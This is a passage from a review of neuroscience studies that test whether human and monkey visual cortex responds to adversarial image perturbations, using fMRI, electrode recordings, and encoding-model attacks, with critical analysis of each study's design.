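
The task was very unlikely to detect a weak influence, though. Faces are easy to tell from objects, and half the pictures already showed something animate, so a bias towards "gibbon" could not cause a mistake on those. The statistical test also treated each person's four scores as if they came from four different people, which makes small differences harder to find.

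### Han's differences in the cortex

For each region and each version, the team calculated the difference in activity between every pair of the 48 pictures, which gave 1,128 differences. They then correlated these sets of differences with each other and with those from the layers of VGG19.

Averaged over brain regions and people, the arrangement of the clean pictures had a small negative correlation with the arrangement of each noisy version. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the brain represents clean and noisy pictures differently. But the correlation was also negative for Gaussian noise, so it isn't evidence of an effect specific to adversarial noise.

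The negative sign is also suspicious. People categorised the noisy pictures as easily as the clean ones, and a noisy face still differs from a noisy object in most of the ways that a clean face differs from a clean object, so a reliable measurement should give a positive correlation. The team attribute the small values to fMRI's low signal-to-noise ratio, which their design made worse. They took one brain image six seconds after each picture appeared. The blood response lasts several seconds and the pictures were often only two seconds apart, so each brain image also contained responses to neighbouring pictures. The team also showed each version in its own scanning runs, so drift between runs can look like a difference between versions.

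The comparison with VGG19 is the only result that distinguishes the attacks from random noise. It compared people's brain responses with the network's arrangement of the clean pictures, averaged over layers. Responses to the PGD pictures correlated significantly with that arrangement in all six regions the team analysed. Responses to the Carlini and Wagner pictures did so in V1, V2 and the fusiform gyrus, which lies on the underside of the temporal lobe. Responses to the clean and Gaussian pictures did not correlate significantly with it in any region.

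None of the three readings of filtering predicts this. If anything, brain responses to clean pictures should be closest to a network's representation of those pictures, and earlier studies found such a match in human cortex for ordinary photographs. The lack of a match here suggests that the scans missed a known effect. Finding a significant correlation in one condition but not in another also doesn't establish that the two conditions differ.

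Han and colleagues conclude that early visual cortex may represent adversarial noise differently, and that a mechanism higher in the pathway counters the effect. If the PGD result is real, this correction would have to happen very late, because the difference was still present in lateral occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus.

The team also did not test whether the responses moved towards those for a gibbon. Their method, representational similarity analysis, was badly suited to detecting such a shift because it uses only the differences between responses. All 48 pictures had the same target, and when a whole set of responses shifts in one direction, the differences between them stay about the same.

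Even a clear difference in V1 would have been weak evidence against early suppression, because the noise in these images was strong enough to see. The retina could filter out faint perturbations and still transmit strong ones.

### Perturbations large enough to see

Zhang and colleagues chose 40 photographs of dogs, birds, cars, fruit and aquatic animals that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, classified with more than 99% confidence. They made two adversarial counterparts of each. For the first, they started with the average of all ImageNet pictures and used gradients to alter it until AlexNet assigned it to the original photograph's class with more than 99% confidence. People see only meaningless noise in these images. For the second, they added noise to the photograph until AlexNet misclassified it. People still recognise the object, so only this second set contains the kind of adversarial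 perturbation that the filtering hypothesis concerns.

They did not use the gradient to make the perturbed photographs. Instead, they repeated a random search:

1. Add a random amount between −5 and 5 to every pixel value.
2. Keep the result if AlexNet's probability for the chosen wrong class has gone up, and otherwise discard it.
3. Stop when that probability exceeds 0.5.

This is an inefficient way to attack a network. If the network's response is roughly linear over such small changes, about half of the random patterns help, each only slightly. After 100 accepted rounds, a typical pixel value would have moved by 29 on the 0-to-255 scale, but the component along the gradient would be only about 2% of the change's total length. The rest would be ordinary noise, so this experiment, like Han's, mostly tested how the brain responds to visible noise.

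The team had also used a gradient-based method to make a set of adversarial images, which AlexNet misclassified with over 99% confidence. They decided against scanning people with this set because the changes were hardly visible, and they thought showing the original and altered versions would amount to showing the same picture twice.

This reasoning assumes that a change people can't see doesn't affect activity in the cortex, which is the point in dispute. If two pictures looked the same but evoked different activity in object-selective areas, that would be direct evidence for late correction. The scans the team left out would therefore have been more informative than the ones they ran.

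It is somewhat uncertain which pictures people saw. *Representation of adversarial images in deep neural networks and the human brain* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2018), which appears to report the same experiment, describes the perturbed photographs as products of gradient optimisation. The 2021 paper is more detailed and explains why the team rejected gradient-optimised images, so it is probably right.

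### Similar patterns in every region

People looked at each image for two seconds and judged whether it showed an animal. The researchers located V1 to V4 separately in each person, and identified lateral occipital cortex by its stronger response to intact than to scrambled pictures. In each region, they kept the 200 points on the cortical surface where the arrangement of the original photographs was most consistent across presentations.

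The arrangement of the perturbed photographs correlated with that of the originals in almost every brain region of all three people, but the arrangement of the meaningless noise images did so in only 4 of 15 tests. In every region of every person, the perturbed photographs were closer to the originals than the noise images were.

Encoding models led to the same conclusion. The team trained 120 models, one for each combination of person, brain region and AlexNet layer, to predict brain responses to the original photographs from that layer's activity. Of these, 113 also predicted responses to the perturbed photographs better than chance, but only 9 did so for the noise images, where about 6 would be expected by chance.

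One of the three participants was an author. The significance tests resampled points in the brain rather than participants, so the p-values apply only to these three brains. The pattern is consistent enough that more participants would probably show it too. It is also unsurprising, because the perturbed photographs look like the originals and the noise images don't.

### AlexNet as a control for the brain

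Zhang and colleagues ran the same similarity analysis on AlexNet, and the results limit what their brain data can show. AlexNet gave the perturbed photographs the wrong labels, yet the arrangement of these photographs still correlated with that of the originals in all eight layers, although the correlation declined from the first layers to the last. AlexNet labelled the noise images like the originals, but they were closer to the originals than the perturbed photographs were only in the output layer.

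The team present this as a difference between AlexNet and the brain, where representation and perception agree. But it also works as a control experiment, because the perturbations fooled AlexNet and the analysis still found similar arrangements in the layers that led to the wrong answer. The same analysis could therefore have found similar arrangements in human cortex even if the perturbations had shifted activity there by a comparable amount.

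For example, suppose two photographs lie 100 units apart in the activity of some layer, and one of them is 8 units from the boundary with another class. A perturbation that moves it 10 units towards that boundary changes its label but alters its distance from the other photograph by at most 10%, so a table of such distances hardly changes.

Zhang's result is therefore compatible with all three explanations. The patterns would be similar if the retina had removed the perturbation or if the cortex gave its features little weight, and they could be similar if the perturbation had shifted activity in lateral occipital cortex and a later area had corrected the effect. Comparing perturbed photographs with meaningless noise is too weak a test to distinguish these explanations. A stricter test would compare responses to the original photograph with responses to a second showing of it, to the perturbed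 version, and to a version with the same amount of untuned noise. This would show whether the perturbation makes the match worse than it is for the second showing, and whether untuned noise does so equally.

The similarity in V1 can't show where any filtering happens either. The researchers point out that the responses they measured probably include feedback, so a correction made in higher visual areas could produce a clean-looking pattern in V1.

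### What a voxel can miss

Part of the difficulty is fMRI itself, because decoding pictures from its signal takes heavy spatial averaging, as *Cross-Modal Alignment between Visual Stimuli and Neural Responses in the Visual Cortex* (2025) notes.

Averaging within each voxel can hide a large effect. Suppose a perturbation changes the firing of each of 100,000 neurons in a voxel by 10%, up or down at random. If the blood signal follows average firing, the voxel's response changes by about 0.03%, which no scanner would detect. If every neuron instead fired 1% more, the voxel's response would change by 1%, even though each neuron had changed only a tenth as much.

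fMRI also averages over time. A perturbation that affected the cortex for only the first 50 ms, before inhibition or feedback cancelled it, would account for a sixth of the activity during Han's 300 ms displays and a fortieth during Zhang's two-second ones. Han's shorter displays were the better choice for detecting such a trace, but their measurements were noisier.

Brain scans give inconsistent results even when people see the same photographs again. At a conference session recorded in Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2026), Jacob Prince and colleagues reported on 2,091 voxels in a face-selective region, from one of the largest fMRI datasets. When they divided the trials into two sets and averaged each, a typical voxel's responses in one set correlated with those in the other at only 0.37. A new denoising method raised the correlation to 0.58.

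Electrode recordings are much less noisy than fMRI. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared networks with early visual cortex and found similarity scores of 0.15 to 0.30 for macaque electrode recordings and 0.01 to 0.08 for human fMRI. The paper attributes the gap to noise in fMRI, although the monkeys and the people had seen different pictures.

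A good fMRI test of small perturbations is still possible. A more suitable analysis would train a classifier to tell, say, cats from dogs using the brain activity that clean photographs evoke. It would then measure whether a perturbation towards "dog" shifts the activity towards the dog side more than a flipped copy of the same perturbation does. Unlike a table of pairwise differences, this measure can average over every picture in the experiment. If the shift were a tenth of the trial-to-trial variation, about 800 trials per condition would place it two standard errors above zero. Han's team collected 1,344 trials for each version across their 14 participants, so this much scanning is feasible, but the design would have to change to include more than one target class and a flipped control.

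### Attacks on models of visual cortex

More recently, researchers have attacked encoding models of the cortex, which lets them try millions of perturbations without scanning anyone. The first report, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2024), found that models of human fMRI responses are highly vulnerable to small perturbations. A follow-up, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Murty, 2025), limited the changes to 3/255. All the models it tested predicted responses to new photographs well, with correlations above 0.46, but perturbations could move some models' predictions much further than others'. With each measure scaled to its maximum, the variance between models was 0.002 for accuracy and 0.025 for robustness.

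The fullest version is the study by McNeal and Ratan Murty, which limited the l2 size to 5 and repeated the tests with a nearly equivalent l-infinity limit of 3/255. The team defined a voxel's sensitivity as

s = max |r(x + δ) − r(x)|, over all perturbations δ within the limit

where r(x) is the model's predicted response to image x. For every image they ran one attack to raise the prediction and one to lower it, and kept the larger change. The whole study took nearly two million attacks.

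In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face moved the predicted response of the brain's face region beyond its expected range. Shuffled noise of the same strength barely changed the prediction. Standard models were highly sensitive even to perturbations with an l2 norm of 1.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* offers an explanation for why models can agree on photographs but disagree so much about perturbations. Photographs hardly vary in some directions, so fitting a model to responses to photographs provides little information about those directions, and the model can end up with large weights there by accident.

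For example, a voxel might respond only to feature 1, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. A model of the voxel gives feature 1 the correct weight of 1, but also gives a weight of 10 to feature 2, which has a standard deviation of only 0.01. On photographs, this mistake adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the predictions still correlate with the true responses at 0.995. An attack that raises feature 2 by 0.5 changes the prediction by 5 but doesn't change the voxel's actual response.

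The mapping from network to brain seems to cause part of the problem. McNeal and colleagues found that mappings that used only a few of the network's features were up to 51% more robust, without losing accuracy. In their two earlier reports, they also found that adversarial training made the models predict brain responses less accurately, but in the fuller study they describe the accuracy of standard and robust models as similar. Any loss of accuracy from adversarial training is evidently small or depends on the details.

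These studies show that at most a few of the standard encoding models can be right about how the brain responds to small image changes, because different models are most sensitive to changes in almost unrelated directions. It is less clear that the least sensitive model is the most accurate. McNeal and Ratan Murty reason that a model of the brain should not change its predictions when people can't see any change in the image. This assumes that imperceptible perturbations don't change the cortex's response. Zhang's team made the same assumption, which is why they didn't scan people viewing such perturbations. If the late-correction reading is right, the assumption is wrong, and some sensitivity in a model of the cortex would be realistic.

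In slides for a November 2025 talk on the work of McNeal and Ratan Murty, a sketch of how strongly the brain itself responds as perturbations grow is labeled "We don't know yet!"

### Scans with images made from brain models

Several groups have scanned people's brains while they viewed model-made images, but most of these images were entirely new rather than slightly altered photographs. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, used encoding models to select or generate images that should strongly activate a region. These evoked higher responses than images predicted to evoke an average response, and synthetic images made with a model of the viewer's own brain worked better than ones made with models of other people's. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*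 (2025) reports similar success in early and high-level visual areas. Images made using an encoding model's gradient can evidently activate human cortex, at least when nothing limits how much the image may change.

The strongest test of whether standard or robust networks better predict brain responses comes from a study of hearing. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared a network trained to recognise spoken words with an adversarially trained version of it. Encoding models built on each network predicted responses to natural sounds in human auditory cortex almost equally well, because their predictions were nearly the same. The researchers then synthesised sounds for which the two models' predictions were as unrelated as possible, and scanned six new people. The robust model's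 accuracy was slightly higher for these sounds than for natural ones, while the standard model's fell almost to zero.

So where the two models' predictions differed, the standard model was wrong about the cortex, which supports McNeal and Ratan Murty's preference for robust models. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also reports an advantage for robust models in vision. But Skrill's sounds were plainly different from natural ones, so that experiment doesn't show how the cortex responds to a change people can't detect.

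McNeal and Ratan Murty increased the size of perturbations until they changed a model's prediction by a fixed amount. Robust models needed much larger perturbations than non-robust models did, and these visibly altered what the picture showed. Perturbations aimed at the face region made images look more or less like faces, and those meant to increase the scene region's response turned people into parts of the background. These perturbations also changed other models' predictions more than noise of the same size did. If the brain resembles the robust models, object-selective areas should respond little to faint noise and much more to changes in content, which would fit the different-features reading.

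At the same Vision Sciences Society session in May 2026, McNeal and Ratan Murty reported a first test. They scored 21 encoding models by how well the perturbations computed on one model worked on the others. Images designed with the high-scoring models controlled brain activity better, in both macaques and human fMRI data. The abstract gives no perturbation sizes, and the high-scoring models were the ones whose perturbations made meaningful changes to the picture. No published brain-scan study appears to have measured how human visual cortex responds to adversarial perturbations that people cannot see.

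## Small perturbations that move single sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex

In 2022, Guo and colleagues used electrodes to measure how monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex responds to image perturbations that people can't see. They computed the perturbations to change the firing of single neural sites, rather than to fool a network.

They wanted to test the common belief that a vision network whose internal responses resemble a primate's will be as hard to fool as a primate seems to be. The V1 front ends and the neural guidance described earlier both draw on this belief, which assumes that the neurons themselves are robust.

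### Measuring the sensitivity of a site

For an image x, the sensitivity of a site at perturbation size ε is

s = max |r(x + δ) − r(x)| / σ, over all perturbations δ with an l2 size of at most ε

Here r is the site's firing rate, and σ is the standard deviation of its firing rates across clean images. If σ is 40 spikes per second and the most effective perturbation raises the response to one picture from 80 to 120, the sensitivity is 1. A sensitivity of 4 would be a shift across nearly the whole normal range, since about 95% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

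Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with the units of an artificial network, whose outputs have no natural scale. Doubling a unit's output and halving the weights applied to it would not affect the network's final output. The change caused by a perturbation and σ would both double, so the sensitivity would stay the same. McNeal and Ratan Murty later used a similar measure, without the division, for models of human brain responses, and they warn against comparing its values across brain regions.

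### Six days of recording and refitting

For a network unit, projected gradient descent (PGD) can search for the maximum directly. For a neuron, the attacker needs a model that predicts its firing from the pixels. Guo and colleagues improved their model over six days:

1. Record how each site responds to clean photographs.
2. Fit a model to those responses, using the features of an adversarially trained network.
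3. Run PGD on the model to find small changes to a photograph that should greatly change the site's firing.
4. Show the monkey the original and perturbed pictures the next day, and record the responses.
5. Refit the model with the new recordings and attack again.

Each picture was 8 degrees wide and stayed on the screen for 100 ms, followed by 100 ms of grey. The response was the average firing rate between 70 and 170 ms after the picture appeared.

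Using an adversarially trained network was important because attacks on standard encoding models often fail to transfer even to other models. A standard network would therefore have been a poor tool for designing perturbations that change a neuron's response.

Refitting corrects some of the remaining errors. A model fitted only to photographs can have large, mistaken weights, like the false weight of 10 in the earlier voxel example, and an attack relies on exactly those weights. If the site then fails to respond to the perturbed picture, the weight was wrong, and refitting with the new recording reduces it.

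At an l2 size of 1, the perturbations had 2.7 times as much effect on the sixth day as on the second. Random variation in firing can't easily explain this gain. It makes any site look slightly sensitive, because two noisy averages are rarely identical, but it would have done so on both days.

The gain also shows why the results are a lower bound on sensitivity, which is defined by the most effective perturbation of a given size. The researchers could test only the perturbations their model produced. If they had stopped on the second day, they would have measured little more than a third of the effect they measured on the sixth. There is no evidence that the sixth day's model was perfect, so more effective perturbations of the same size probably exist.

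### How far the responses moved

Across 21 sites, IT was about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of adversarially trained networks. This comparison overstates the neurons' robustness, because the researchers had exact gradients for attacking the network units but not the neurons. An equally good attack on the neurons would probably shrink the tenfold difference from the standard network and widen the gap with the robust networks.

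The table shows the results at each perturbation size. The middle column shows how much each pixel value would change if the perturbation were spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture.

| l2 size | Even change, in steps on the 0-to-255 scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Responses shift; people detect the change 51% of the time |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | At one example site, non-preferred pictures evoke as much firing as preferred ones |
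| 4.0 | 2.6 | The same, on average across sites |
| 10 | 6.6 | About 310 spikes per second, against 216 for preferred categories |

A perturbation with an l2 size of 1 is tiny. Rounding a picture to whole steps on the 0-to-255 scale, as an ordinary image file does, changes it by an l2 distance of about 0.4, though rounding errors are random, so their effects on a neuron mostly cancel. People's detection rate of 51% was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the changes were practically invisible. But the detection rate doesn't measure whether the changes influenced what people or monkeys took the picture to be.

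Each site fires more for some categories of object than for others, but a small change to a picture from a non-preferred category could erase the difference. For example, one site preferred pressure gauges, and the researchers altered a picture of a dog until the site fired as it would for a gauge.

This took perturbations with an average l2 size of slightly over 2.5, according to the calibration in the paper's text. The paper's results for the separate sites give a higher average, 4.0 ± 1.6, and 2.5 is the value for the example site. Two unrelated photographs are about 137 apart if the pixel values of each have a standard deviation of 0.25. The perturbation is only 2% to 3% of that distance, yet it changes the site's firing as much as replacing the object would.

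At an l2 size of 10, the perturbed pictures made the sites fire 44% more than pictures from the sites' preferred categories did. These firing rates come from 17 sites in one monkey. Each site usually picks up several neurons, so the rate of 310 spikes a second may be their combined firing. The perturbations were also ten times larger than the ones people failed to detect, so their effect is weaker evidence about invisible changes.

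### What this means for early suppression

IT responded to changes with an l2 size of 1. The signal must have passed through the retina, the geniculate nucleus and early visual cortex to get there, so these stages do not remove every faint perturbation. Kim and colleagues concluded from their simulation that the adversarial signal probably never reaches the cortex, but that is wrong as a general claim about small perturbations, at least in macaques.

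The retina could pass the perturbations Guo and colleagues used and still remove many of those made for standard networks. Guo and colleagues made theirs to change neurons' responses rather than a network's label, and they used a robust network that is largely insensitive to the patterns that fool standard ones. To test this possibility, an experimenter would have to show the monkey both kinds of perturbation at the same l2 size, along with random noise, and compare the responses in V1 and IT.

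The eye may also have weakened the perturbations without removing them. If only a quarter of a signal gets past the retina, a cortex four times as sensitive would respond just as strongly, so recordings from IT alone can't separate filtering in the eye from sensitivity in the cortex. Part of the tenfold difference from the standard ResNet50 could therefore come from early filtering, and part from how the cortex weights features.

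The shifts in IT are consistent with both late correction and the different-features reading, because an adversarially trained network is more likely to find features that primates use. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the animal still sees a dog.

### Sensitive neurons and robust behaviour

The researchers consider their result paradoxical. Robust networks still make many mistakes under attack, even though their units are slightly less sensitive than the monkey's neurons. Yet most researchers assume that primates recognise objects reliably despite small changes to the image. If IT supports recognition and its neurons are this sensitive, some part of this account must be wrong or incomplete.

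Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why single IT neurons appear less robust than primate behaviour. Behaviour may be less robust than people assume, because the usual evidence for its robustness comes from perturbations made for other systems. Alternatively, the population of IT neurons, or an area that receives their output, may correct the errors of single neurons.

Some evidence supports the explanation that behaviour is less robust than assumed. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found that perturbations made with robust networks often change the category people report, at l2 limits of up to 30. A limit of 30 is far above the perturbation sizes that changed responses at single sites, so there may still be some protection between IT and behaviour.

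In a later study of three monkeys, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used nearly invisible changes to push single sites beyond their normal range, and also controlled several sites at once. They suggest that many different IT states may correspond to the same percept. If so, the visual system has nothing to correct when a perturbation moves IT from one of these states to another. But they didn't test whether the monkeys' perception stayed the same.

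### Why a fragile unit need not make a fragile system

In a comment posted in August 2022, critics accepted that the experiment was illuminating but doubted how Guo and colleagues had interpreted and worded the results. They objected that fragile units do not necessarily make the whole system fragile. The title of Guo and colleagues' paper compares "neural representations", but a representation of an object is a pattern across many neurons, and the experiment measured how far perturbations could move each site separately.

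A simple linear readout shows why the objection matters. Suppose 100 neurons each respond +1 to dogs and −1 to cats, relative to their average firing. A later area averages the 100 responses and classifies the image as a dog if the mean is above zero. A clean photograph of a dog gives a mean of 1. Suppose a perturbation with an l2 size of 1 then changes one neuron's response from +1 to −1. The mean falls to 0.98, so the area still classifies the image as a dog.

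An attacker who wants to change the answer must move many neurons together, and the difficulty depends on how far the same change to the picture affects them all. Assume that responses change in proportion to the perturbation and that each neuron can move by 2 for each unit of l2 size. Let c be the overlap between the gradients of any two neurons, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The mean can then move by at most

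2 × √( (1 + 99c) / 100 )

for each unit of l2 size. It has to move by 1 to reach the boundary.

| Overlap c | Largest change in the mean at an l2 size of 1 | l2 size needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.5 |

When the gradients are unrelated, the readout withstands perturbations ten times larger than a single neuron does. This protection comes entirely from averaging. Individual neurons are no more robust in the top row than in the bottom one, and nothing detects or repairs errors.

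Adding neurons protects the system only if their gradients are nearly unrelated. With 10,000 neurons, the attacker needs a perturbation with an l2 size of 50 if the gradients don't overlap, but only 1.6 if the overlap is 0.1, which is hardly more than for 100 neurons with the same overlap. Measuring the sensitivity of single sites, however precisely, doesn't reveal the overlap. The critics are therefore right that conclusions about the whole system need more evidence than single units provide, but a large population isn't automatically safe.

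IT does tolerate some large changes in its neurons' responses. Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter*, recorded from 68 IT neurons in two monkeys while a star, a triangle and a cross appeared alone or together in three positions. Other objects nearby can cut an IT neuron's response by as much as half. A linear readout of the population, of the form

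f(x) = wᵀx + b

could nevertheless report whether a given shape was present. Here x lists the neurons' responses, w their weights, and b sets the threshold. The readout used spikes from only 100 to 200 ms after the picture appeared, and nothing directed the monkeys' attention to any of the shapes, so correction by attention was probably unnecessary.

In their simulations, a neuron's response could shrink or grow without harming recognition, as long as its responses still ranked objects in the same order. For example, a neuron that fires 100 spikes per second for a star and 60 for a cross is still informative if clutter reduces these rates to 50 and 30.

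The perturbations in Guo's experiment disrupted this order by making a non-preferred picture evoke as much firing as a preferred one. IT's tolerance of clutter is therefore weak evidence that it also tolerates adversarial perturbations. The population could still protect recognition if a perturbation disrupts the preferences of only a few neurons, and whether that happens depends on how much the neurons' gradients overlap.

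### Fragile layers inside robust networks

The critics cited a result showing that an artificial network can be more robust as a whole than one of its parts. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) split adversarially trained networks at an inner layer. They attacked the later part by changing that layer's activity directly, with changes scaled to those that adversarial images cause there. On every set of images they tested, the later part was easier to fool this way than the whole network was by changing the image's pixels.

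Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a system's output for each unit of change in its input. If h turns the image into the layer's activity and g turns that activity into the answer, the constant of the whole network f is limited by

L(f) ≤ L(g) × L(h)

The whole is therefore robust if both parts are. If h has a constant of 2 and g has a constant of 0.3, the output can change by at most 0.6 for each unit of change in the image. Kumari and colleagues add that "the converse need not be true", so a robust whole can contain a part that is not robust. If h has a constant of 10, the limit rises to 3, but the largest actual change may be much smaller, because g may be insensitive to the direction in which h is most sensitive.

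This supports the critics' logic, but the monkey case is different. In Kumari's networks the fragile part came after the inner layer, whereas Guo and colleagues tested the equivalent of the part before it, by measuring how changes in the picture affect IT. The robust networks withstood small changes to the image because these could not easily produce the patterns of inner activity that would fool the later layers. The networks evidently did not rely on those layers to correct errors.

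A system can be more robust than one of its parts and still be made less robust by that part's weakness. When Kumari and colleagues briefly trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks on both its input pixels and an inner layer, its accuracy under PGD attack rose from about 47% to 54%. Further adversarial training of the ordinary kind left it at 47%.

### What the monkeys' behaviour would have added

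Guo and colleagues did not measure how the monkeys categorized the perturbed pictures. The human detection test does not show this either, because it measured whether people could notice a change, and the perturbations targeted monkey neurons. An experiment could have a monkey choose between "dog" and "gauge" after each picture while researchers record from many sites. They could then train a readout on responses to clean pictures and compare its predictions for perturbed pictures with the monkey's choices.

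| Readout of IT | Monkey's choices | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts towards the wrong object | Shift with it | Behaviour is less robust than assumed |
| Stays the same | Stay the same | The IT population cancels the effect |
| Shifts towards the wrong object | Stay the same | A later stage corrects the error |

The third outcome would need careful checking, because a readout from a few recorded sites can shift when the attack targets those sites, even if the millions of neurons that the electrodes did not record stay the same. Guo's measurements also end 170 ms after the picture appears, so feedback could return the response to normal later and still leave the monkey time to choose correctly.

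Monkeys can report artificially induced changes in their own IT activity. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a virus to make IT neurons sensitive to light, then activated about a cubic millimetre of cortex with an implanted LED. Two monkeys learned to report whether a trial had included stimulation and were right about 90% of the time.

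When the researchers first briefly changed the picture during each trial, the monkeys often reported stimulation that had not happened. False alarm rates rose from 8% to 39% in one monkey and from 5% to 38% in the other, though both learned within a day to ignore most such changes. The researchers then used the remaining false alarms to select and alter pictures over several rounds, until a picture misled the monkey more than 60% of the time. Such a picture apparently looks much like what the monkey sees when light activates its cortex.

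So the rest of the visual system does not correct every disturbance in IT. But the LED activated a whole patch of neurons at once, whereas Guo's perturbations targeted one site at a time. In the readout example, the LED corresponds to shifting the responses of a large group of neurons together, which is the case where averaging fails.

Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, looked for the stage that determines whether a monkey notices optogenetic stimulation of IT. Earlier experiments had shown that monkeys detect it least well when the screen is blank. In one macaque, the light raised IT firing by similar amounts with and without a picture, so circuits within IT were not suppressing the extra activity. But in an analysis of detectability, the hit rate was 74% with a blank screen and 92% with pictures.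 Karami and colleagues infer that a later area has a threshold, which IT activity is less likely to cross without a picture.

This is some evidence that a later stage controls which disturbances in IT affect perception. But it does little to explain robustness to adversarial perturbations, because those are always added to a picture, and monkeys notice stimulation more easily when they are viewing one. The monkey also only looked at the screen during these recordings, and the threshold might work differently when it has to make a choice.

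Even with a behavioural task, perturbations aimed at single sites would have been a weak test of the monkeys' robustness, because averaging across sites could be enough to keep their choices correct. A stronger test would target the readout with a perturbation that pushes many sites towards the wrong object at once.

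## Perturbations that steer groups of neurons and the behaviour of monkeys

In 2020, researchers tried to push a group of face-responsive monkey neurons towards the wrong category, and in 2025 Gaziv and colleagues steered groups of about ten sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In both experiments the monkeys only kept their eyes on the screen and did not report what they saw, so the evidence about judgement comes from people who viewed the 2020 pictures.

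### Changing one kind of face into another

The 2020 team recorded from two monkeys' face patches, which are regions of IT that respond more to faces than to other objects. They fitted a network to the responses of 22 neurons. Its predictions for new pictures were rough, with a correlation of only 0.4 with the real responses.

They changed human faces towards monkey faces, monkey faces towards human faces, and patches of random noise towards human faces. For each of these they compared several methods at matched sizes:

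- Model-guided changes, found by gradient descent on the fitted network. Most aimed to make the predicted pattern across all 22 neurons match the average pattern for the target category.
- Blending, which mixes in some of the most similar picture from the target category, or a synthetic translation of the original into that category.
- Network attacks, computed to fool 14 image classifiers without using any brain data.
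- Controls, which included random noise, blur, scrambling, and the targeted changes turned upside down.

The team trained classifiers on the neurons' responses to clean pictures to distinguish the two categories, then applied them to the responses to altered pictures. The success rate is the share of altered pictures that the classifiers put in the target category. People took a similar test online, choosing between the two categories for each picture. They saw each picture for at least a second, with no masking pattern afterwards. Four or five people judged each picture.

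The table gives the results at the largest perturbation size.

| Change | Neurons, best targeted method | People, best targeted method | People, best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | Under 50% | 64% (model-guided) | 14% |
| Monkey face to human face | 69% (blending) | 77% (blending) | 31% |
| Noise to human face | 91% (blending) | 94% (blending) | 18% |

The neural results are clear only for noise, where the best control scored 16%. When the team changed monkey faces towards human ones, simply degrading the picture also often made the classifiers answer "human", so the 69% means little. When they changed human faces towards monkey ones, an upside-down version of one blended change scored 16%, which was not significantly lower than any targeted method, although this control did not make people see monkeys.

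The pictures were greyscale, and the smallest perturbation changed a typical pixel by 14 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, the largest by 28. The l2 size was 12 to 25 with one value per pixel, or 21 to 43 with the grey value repeated in three colour channels to allow comparison with perturbations to colour pictures. On the three-channel scale, changing half of people's answers took an l2 size of about 42 for human faces and 36 for monkey faces.

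Perturbations changed what people saw in noise much more easily. With the best methods, participants saw a face about 60% of the time even at the smallest perturbation size, and the halfway point of the fitted curve is about 13, below the range tested. People readily see faces in random patterns, and these participants had instructions to look for faces.

### Whether the changes simply drew the target

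All the perturbations in this experiment had an l2 size above 20. Guo and colleagues argue that at that size an experimenter can change people's answers by pasting in the target, and blending is almost the same as pasting. Replacing a noise picture with the most similar human face is a change of about 65, so an even mixture of the two is a change of about 33. The best attack on the neurons also needed about 33 to succeed half the time. The classifiers therefore switched to "face" when the picture was roughly half face, which isn't a failure of vision.

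When human faces were changed towards monkey faces, the best model-guided method fooled people significantly more often than blending of the same size. The fitted network had evidently captured features that make a face look like a monkey's, so the method could concentrate the permitted change on them. The controls make it unlikely that people were just guessing because the pictures were degraded.

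These results don't rule out that the perturbation may simply have made the picture look like a monkey with a small change. People had time to inspect the picture and still answered "monkey", though they had no way to report a human face with odd markings. If the altered picture contained the features that distinguish monkey faces, a visual system that filtered them out would also be worse at recognising monkeys. This part of the experiment therefore fits the different-features reading, which predicts that perturbations built from features that primates use should affect both IT and judgement.

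Pictures that shifted the monkeys' neural responses further towards the target category also tended to fool more people, with correlations of at least 0.24 across individual pictures. These correlations were about as strong as the consistency of the measurements allowed, even though the neural responses and the judgements came from different species.

The classifiers got half their answers wrong at l2 sizes of only 2.2 and 3.2 for the two kinds of face, so people withstood changes 11 to 19 times larger. The team point out that this comparison overstates the difference, because attacks are much easier to optimise on a network than on a brain.

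### Perturbations made for networks had almost no effect

The attack that failed is more informative about filtering than the ones that worked. For both kinds of face, perturbations computed for the 14 classifiers fooled those classifiers almost every time, even at the smallest size tested. They did not affect how the monkeys' neurons represented the pictures, and they were generally ineffective on people. Model-guided changes of the same size were much more effective on people.

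Late correction does not easily explain this. If IT had first responded to the perturbation and then recovered, its activity should have shifted towards the wrong category early in the response. The team applied their classifiers to successive 10 ms slices of activity and found no consistent evidence of such a shift.

Early suppression doesn't explain it well either. The largest perturbations changed a typical pixel by 28 steps, which is easily visible, so the eye cannot have removed them. Blurring is also a less likely explanation, because the team penalised fine-grained noise when computing the perturbations. The remaining possibility is that the perturbations reached the cortex but changed features that have little effect on face neurons.

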